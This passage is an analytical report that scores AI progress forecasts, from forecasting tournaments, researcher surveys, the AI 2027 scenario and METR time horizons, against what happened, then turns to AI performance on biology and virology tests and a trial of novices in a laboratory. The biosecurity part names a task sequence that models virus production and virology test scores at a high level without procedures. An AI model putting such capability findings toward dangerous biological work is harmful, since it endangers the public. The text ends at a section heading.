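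The largest test of superforecasters against specialists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 questions had come due, and the institute behind the tournament scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

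| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more.

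The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also predicted that machines would remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So the AI errors do not come from a general habit of underrating new technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, which makes the superforecasters' weakness on AI more notable.

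#### LEAP's coding and mathematics questions

The institute's regular survey, LEAP, has covered coding more directly. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built from programming competitions. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately, reaching the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* treats this score as the lowest value at which the question can resolve, even though the problems change from quarter to quarter and later scores may be lower.

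Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 53% as the best score on medium problems in mid-2025, when the best model scored zero on hard problems. The LEAP question concerns hard problems, so 33% is the relevant figure. Todd may have confused the two tiers, although a model that solved eight of 15 hard problems would also score 53%.

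A reader of the institute's article pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard set by solving five of its 15 problems, and that the four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If the 15 were a random sample of hard competition problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from about 15% to 58%. The lower end is just above what experts expected for 2026 and far below what they expected for 2030. The result is therefore good evidence that the 2026 forecast was too low, but much weaker evidence that progress was five years ahead.

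AI progress more clearly outran forecasts on FrontierMath. LEAP's experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on the FrontierMath problems that Bengio and colleagues describe as undergraduate-level. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which he says was more bullish than most. AI systems reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

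For the 80% time horizon, the forecasts have held up better than Todd suggests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best model's horizon would be by the end of the year, giving 1.5 hours as the starting point. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Todd writes that models reached three hours in April, but METR posted the measurement, 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. Todd may be dating the model rather than the measurement.

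That result beat the public's forecast but was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. With more than seven months to go, both of those higher forecasts will probably prove too low. However, Mythos Preview dates from early 2026 and already existed when the survey opened, so some of what looked like three weeks of sudden progress was a delay in publishing a measurement.

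### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its first survey asked 352 of them when AI would pass 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But progress in language, including programming, was faster than the researchers had expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower.

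The forecasts in the second survey, in mid-2022, were less accurate. Researchers thought AI was years away from writing a history essay for a high-school class or answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the combined forecasts gave two coding milestones at least a 50% chance each of being reached by 2028. The first was an AI system building a payment-processing website from scratch on its own, and the second was one downloading and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose). Nobody has formally scored these milestones. But RE-Bench includes a problem on fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end of 2025 an AI system was averaging above the human reference score on the problems it attempted.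 AI has probably reached the fine-tuning milestone ahead of the 2028 date. The payment site is harder to judge because it must be secure and work with real banks, as well as run.

Researchers' forecasts for more distant goals have moved much earlier. AI Impacts uses each of its surveys to estimate the year by which respondents collectively see a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that this year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. If researchers had made full use of the evidence each time, the date should have moved later about as often as earlier. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, and the respondents differ between surveys, but the trend is consistent with researchers repeatedly underestimating progress.

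These dates still depend heavily on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% year was 2098, 56 years later, though the two goals sound nearly identical. Even for a single definition, the wording of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review.

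The sample is also incomplete. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers for the latest survey, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to survey. Those people are also the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

### Did almost everyone expect too little?

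In October 2026, Todd claimed that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest off, with AI experts somewhat closer, and thinks company leaders were usually the only ones who were too optimistic.

He scored forecasts for December 2026 in October, which is a problem for the claim. By then progress could already have exceeded a forecast, but it could not yet have fallen short of one. The bias is worse for longer forecasts. If ten forecasts for 2030 were right on average, with five too slow and five too fast, any that could be settled in 2026 would be among the slow five, because a 2030 forecast can be settled four years early only if progress has already exceeded it. A scorecard from 2026 would therefore show only underestimates.

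The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because its questions all came due at the end of 2025, and its errors are the most evenly split between too high and too low. But the 2022 tournament also largely avoids the problem, and its AI forecasts were clearly too low.

The misses are also not independent, because a single advance in language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000. If one underlying surprise caused all four, the combined probability could be as high as 2.3%, the figure for the olympiad alone, and the record would be closer to one bad miss than to four. Todd's own formal record has the same weakness. Three of the five outcomes he forecast for LEAP fell within his intervals, and he forecast much slower progress than occurred on the other two,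 FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

AI Digest's respondents were self-selected and expected unusually fast progress, so their good benchmark forecasts do not show that experts in general predicted well, though they do show that progress on the benchmarks did not outrun everyone's expectations. Within the group, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts does not show whose long-range timeline is right. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100.

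Todd's judgement of company leaders seems too kind. He suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. At the slow end of that range, they overestimated the pace threefold, a larger error than the AI Digest median made on Cybench. Other public predictions are too loose to score. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes the journalist Kevin Roose's view that one or more companies would soon claim to have created artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. A company could fulfil that prediction by making the claim, even if the claim were false.

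Forecasts about the wider economy have mostly held. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there has been none. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI use at work therefore grew faster than forecast, but the gap was much smaller than on FrontierMath.

With these allowances, Todd is right that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress on benchmarks, and mostly right that experts did too. He is also right about revenue, which even the bullish respondents to AI Digest greatly underestimated. He overstates the case if "AI progress" includes effects on jobs and output, or if "almost everyone" includes the people who follow AI most closely.

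### Why forecasters erred

The most damaging mistake was probably using the wrong trend. The faster progress since 2024 continued, but Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one.

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts look like the same mistake a year later. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate. The four-month pace since 2024 would give about 6.4 hours, and Todd predicted six.

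Todd also admits that he used to think in percentage points. He now regards a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as about the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in points sees almost no progress in the rise from 2% to 4%, and so expects almost none the next year. This habit misleads forecasters most on new and difficult benchmarks, where scores start close to zero.

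Many forecasters relied on how hard the questions looked instead of how fast scores were rising. Several of AI Digest's respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because the tasks seemed difficult. On OSWorld, cautious respondents argued that language models were poor at interpreting screens. Few people knew at the time that an agent can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen. The more successful forecasters did not need to know this as long as they trusted the trend.

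Others guessed wrong about how companies would behave. Some respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. Anyone who expected so little spending would naturally expect slower progress too. A reader who had consulted the tournament's full report commented under the Planned Obsolescence article that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. That discussion seems to have made the experts' forecast worse.

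Forecasters can also overestimate progress after a surprise. After o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% in a single step, AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much further it would rise. So did an Epoch AI writer, who predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

Overconfidence is another problem. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI. On one, about how AI would rank against human entrants in a programming contest, people gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. He found the same thing on every question, among both sceptics and people who expected rapid progress.

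Some of the problems come from the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers showed that it had misreported the answers to a question about future scenarios. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge events, rather than estimating how likely each scenario was.

Superforecasters may also have been at a disadvantage because they earned their reputation mostly in slow-changing fields, where "about the same as last year" is a strong forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly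 beat the extended trend. For AI since 2024, extending the trend would have served most panels better than their own judgement, provided they measured it from 2024 rather than 2019.

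## Scenarios and trend models scored against results

Survey respondents mostly give a number without showing how they reached it. Other forecasters derive their dates from a written scenario or a mathematical model, so when they are wrong, anyone can look for the assumption that failed. The best-known example is *AI 2027*. Its authors have graded it in public and changed their forecasts several times since.

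### How *AI 2027* got its dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors drew on trend extrapolations, role-playing exercises and expert comments. They also gave figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI would speed up AI research.

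A separate model supported the date for automated coding. The team simulated many ways time horizons might grow, and in some simulations a "superhuman coder" arrived in March 2027, as in the story. Each simulation also gives a time horizon for every earlier month, so people could test the 2027 date against METR's measurements long before then.

The authors never expected every detail to come true. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Eli Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story adopt. The date was also earlier than the authors' medians, and Todd describes it as their mode, the single most likely date. The mode is earlier than the median because AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a year or two earlier.

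### Measuring the pace against the story

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace ratio. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The team had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. In log-odds, the actual rise was about 0.16 of the predicted rise.

Results on other measures were closer to the story. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph the team originally published had an error that made the curve rise faster, and the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast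 as that curve.

Overall, the team put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the story's pace. It first averaged the predictions within each category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The plain average of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%.

The team estimates a date by dividing the scenario's duration by the relative pace of progress. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches automated coding about 1.75 years later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 1.75/0.65, or 2.7 years, which gives the end of 2027. At 75%, it takes 2.3 years, which gives mid-2027. These dates assume that the relative pace stays constant, and the team expected slower growth in computing power to push them back further.

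*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The update left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had scored so badly, and some predictions about computing power that had mostly been on pace.

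The story's less quantitative predictions have a mixed record. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, though these were the easiest to verify. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered the early-2026 chapter on coding automation accurate and the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In the story, China's government had by then merged the country's AI projects, but the team had seen no sign of this. Public concern about AI had also grown much less than the story predicted.

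A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, while uplift, the measure closest to the story's main mechanism, was only 17% of what the team had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. The team says uplift scored low mainly because they had overestimated it at the start of the story.

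### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 timelines model in December of that year. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, had found mistakes in the old model. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the main correction would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months.

The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The team estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating from an "anchor", something measurable today.

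The first anchor was the time horizon, which at 80% reliability was about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, that is 11 doublings away. At four months per doubling, this would take 44 months, until October 2029. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 27 months, until May 2028.

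The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why people who agree about today's horizon can disagree by years about when the Automated Coder will arrive. In August, the team called two weaknesses of this anchor "huge": nobody knows how quickly the doubling time will shorten, or whether any finite horizon is long enough.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their forecast dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's new task suite and newly measured models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

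| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

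#### Coding uplift and revenue

The August update added two anchors. One is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the Automated Coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

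Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, ending in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, while the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would move it to September 2027. The doubling time is also doubtful, because the team estimated it partly from two Anthropic surveys, one of which gave a median for 30 heavy users of the company's coding agent and the other a geometric mean for a different group. A reader raised a more basic objection, that a large speed-up for human programmers does not show that AI could work without them.

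The other new anchor is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the team extrapolated this trend to the revenue it thought an Automated Coder would earn. It gave this anchor less weight because that revenue figure is largely a guess and sales depend on more than what the models can do.

The three anchors gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before he chose his uplift parameters.

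### The November 2026 update

After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The team tried several methods:

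| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

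These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so one error could affect several of them. The last method also starts from a model that the new evidence had just contradicted. Kokotajlo's version keeps only the simulations that match, which are the few that were already the most extreme. The date moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because fewer of the simulations with very rapid growth fit both figures.

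Others had also expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

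#### Behind and ahead at once

*AI 2027* has time horizons growing too fast, even if AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario, as METR's estimate implies. A central simulation has an 80% horizon of three working weeks, about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate of the current benchmark horizon, derived from ECI scores, works out at about nine hours. The difference is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months at the recent rate.

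AI may be more useful to researchers at a given time horizon than the authors assumed. In that case, research would accelerate early even if benchmark results arrived late. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

The speed-up figures are also easy to confuse. The forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold, whereas the 1.7 in November refers to all progress, including progress from adding more computing power. The November figure can therefore be ahead of the forecast. If half of progress comes from software research and AI speeds up only that half, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

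### Extending METR's original trend

A much simpler forecast was to take METR's March 2025 result, a doubling every seven months, and continue it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current scale. After m months, the forecast is therefore 60 × 2^(m/7) minutes. The pace ratios below compare doublings:

| Model | Months later | Forecast | Measured | Pace ratio |
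|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 73 minutes | 121 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 109 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 146 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours | 2.1 |

Under the forecast, the horizon would have doubled 1.7 times over the year to February 2026, but it doubled 3.6 times. The forecast was below METR's confidence interval for all four models. METR's later correction does not change this conclusion, since even a 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes. Uncertainty in the starting value matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval extended to 106 minutes, and starting there would raise the forecast for Opus 4.6 to 5.8 hours, just inside that model's interval.

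*AI 2027* had predicted faster growth than METR's seven-month doubling trend. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, had worked on the scenario, but METR's later measurements supported him.

Others were slower to rely on the faster trend. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* noted that AI agents might match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade" if recent trends held. A three-month project is about 500 working hours, roughly seven doublings beyond GPT-5's time horizon. Those doublings would take until October 2029 at seven months each, or until about the end of 2027 at four months each. Both dates are well within a decade, though agents with a benchmark horizon of 500 hours might still be unable to handle real research projects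 of that length.

### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made ten predictions in January 2026 for what AI would do by the end of the year. For each of five kinds of task, she chose an easier version that she gave about an 80% chance of success and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

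| Kind of task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not quite | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
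| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal: ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. The scores alone support that judgment less strongly. Her probabilities add up to five successes by the end of December, and by mid-August there were two clear successes, one probable and two disputed. Progress would be slightly behind her forecast if none of the three uncertain cases counted, but if all of them did, AI would have reached the full year's expected total in about seven months.

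She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The wedding is an exception because it involves venues, suppliers and a changing seating plan, and she thinks agents' unreliability and poor judgement would be serious problems there.

### Disputes over extrapolation

Naam also uses data from Google to argue against extrapolating benchmark trends. He estimates that AI there succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes, even shorter than the tasks at OpenAI. By his estimate, the original *AI 2027* forecast for real tasks is more than 100 times too high.

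A gap between benchmarks and real work would not necessarily invalidate the forecasts, and Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team foresaw one. If the gap stayed at the 33-fold he finds between ECI-based estimates and OpenAI's tasks, it would delay a given real-world horizon by five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the gap at only two- or threefold for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies and does not find it growing rapidly. Part of the disagreement may arise because Naam uses 80% reliability horizons, while Redwood's main comparison uses 50%.

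Redwood's forecaster made a different error. He expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but it was around 20 times as long. So a single trend line can be far too low for one kind of coding and too high for another. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

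Sceptics also doubt that faster AI research would keep accelerating itself. In September 2026, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of progress is costing more. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from weak to extremely strong. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

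Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two more specific objections to the November update. First, Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, the growth could explain a 1.24-fold acceleration without any increase in AI's help. Second, evidence that AI can automate AI research does not show that it will soon match top experts in every other field, where good data may be scarce. The second objection does not affect the forecast of a superhuman researcher, but it weakens the case for the 35% to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028.

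The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect much slower progress, with a median date of 2050 for general AI. Their benchmark forecasts were too low, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. That does not refute their median, because an AI that automated coding in 2028 could still fall far short of the institute's broad definition of general AI.

### Learning from errors or refitting the model

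Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors lengthened their timelines during 2025. That November, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the original was "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that general AI would probably not arrive this decade. Marcus was right that the future was far more likely to depart from the scenario than to follow it, though that is true of any scenario so detailed. But he treated one revision as settling the matter, and Kokotajlo's next three revisions shortened the timelines.

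Moving dates both earlier and later is a reasonable sign of learning, unlike the steady drift towards earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys. But Tadepalli sees a bias in how people updated on METR's report, calling their updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

The model does not fit every outcome either. In August the team gave a clear probability, and then got a result it had thought very unlikely. The team's response is more worrying. It explored several explanations for the error without reaching a firm conclusion, but kept the model's structure and parameters for one of its new forecasts. Lifland had written in August that his original 2030 estimate for a superhuman coder looked better than his old model's December 2028. Three months later he expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Such a large change seems too confident, because it is based mainly on an estimate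 whose most important evidence is redacted. Mowshowitz moved less, and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The 2027 forecast will also be hard to score. Since August, the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave them untested. The milestone depends on whether a company would rather keep its AI researchers or its human ones, a choice no company is likely to face.

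## Tests of scientific work, from molecule design to mathematics

Some scientific work, such as mathematics written in computer code, is almost as easy to check as software, while other work takes weeks to check in a laboratory. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, by decades in one survey, but overestimated its effect in the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

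### Designing molecules

Two kinds of AI system help to design molecules. Specialised generative models learn from databases of known proteins or chemical compounds and produce new candidates, such as a protein shaped to attach to a particular target, but they cannot read a paper or plan a project. A general-purpose agent can plan the work, call a specialised model as a tool, sort the results and suggest which candidates to make. Time horizons and the ECI measure general-purpose systems, so they could miss a large advance in specialised ones.

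The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of laboratory-tested designs that work as intended. Computers can score candidates before testing, but the scores are only predictions. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would work, and a scoring program passes every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it would pass 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, for a hit rate of about 9%. That is 91 times the rate from picking at random, but the laboratory still has to find out which ones work. If an agent generated ten times as many candidates, the hit rate would stay the same unless the scoring also improved.

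General-purpose agents were still unreliable at this kind of design in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute asked models to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them. But they struggled to finish the design and made errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. Even so, the institute thinks AI help might cut the work from weeks to days for someone who can correct such errors.

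### Advice for laboratory work

AI systems have done much better at answering questions about experiments. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Experts with PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 their scores were up to 60% higher.

The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts on troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work.

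The institute also tested whether AI helps people without a scientific background write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate the difference in success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would have been 54%.

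These tests mostly measure what AI or its users can write. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute tested only some of the protocols in a laboratory. Results were less favourable on another troubleshooting benchmark, ProtocolQA, where OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% in 2026, below the expert baseline of 54%.

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on virology questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

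By spring 2025, AI already outscored most individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Whether such a score should change estimates of the risk depends on how much the answers help a person in a laboratory.

### The trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

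Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
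| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row includes only nine successes in total, so it provides very little evidence about AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

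The researchers therefore built a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success, had no effect or more than doubled it. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to give it less weight than the planned comparison.

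AI's help looks somewhat better when measured by partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people get started and follow a procedure, but it was much worse at choosing materials for the DNA task, where models often gave wrong sequences.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's own studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder, so neither result shows what effect heavier use would have.

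#### What forecasters expected from the trial

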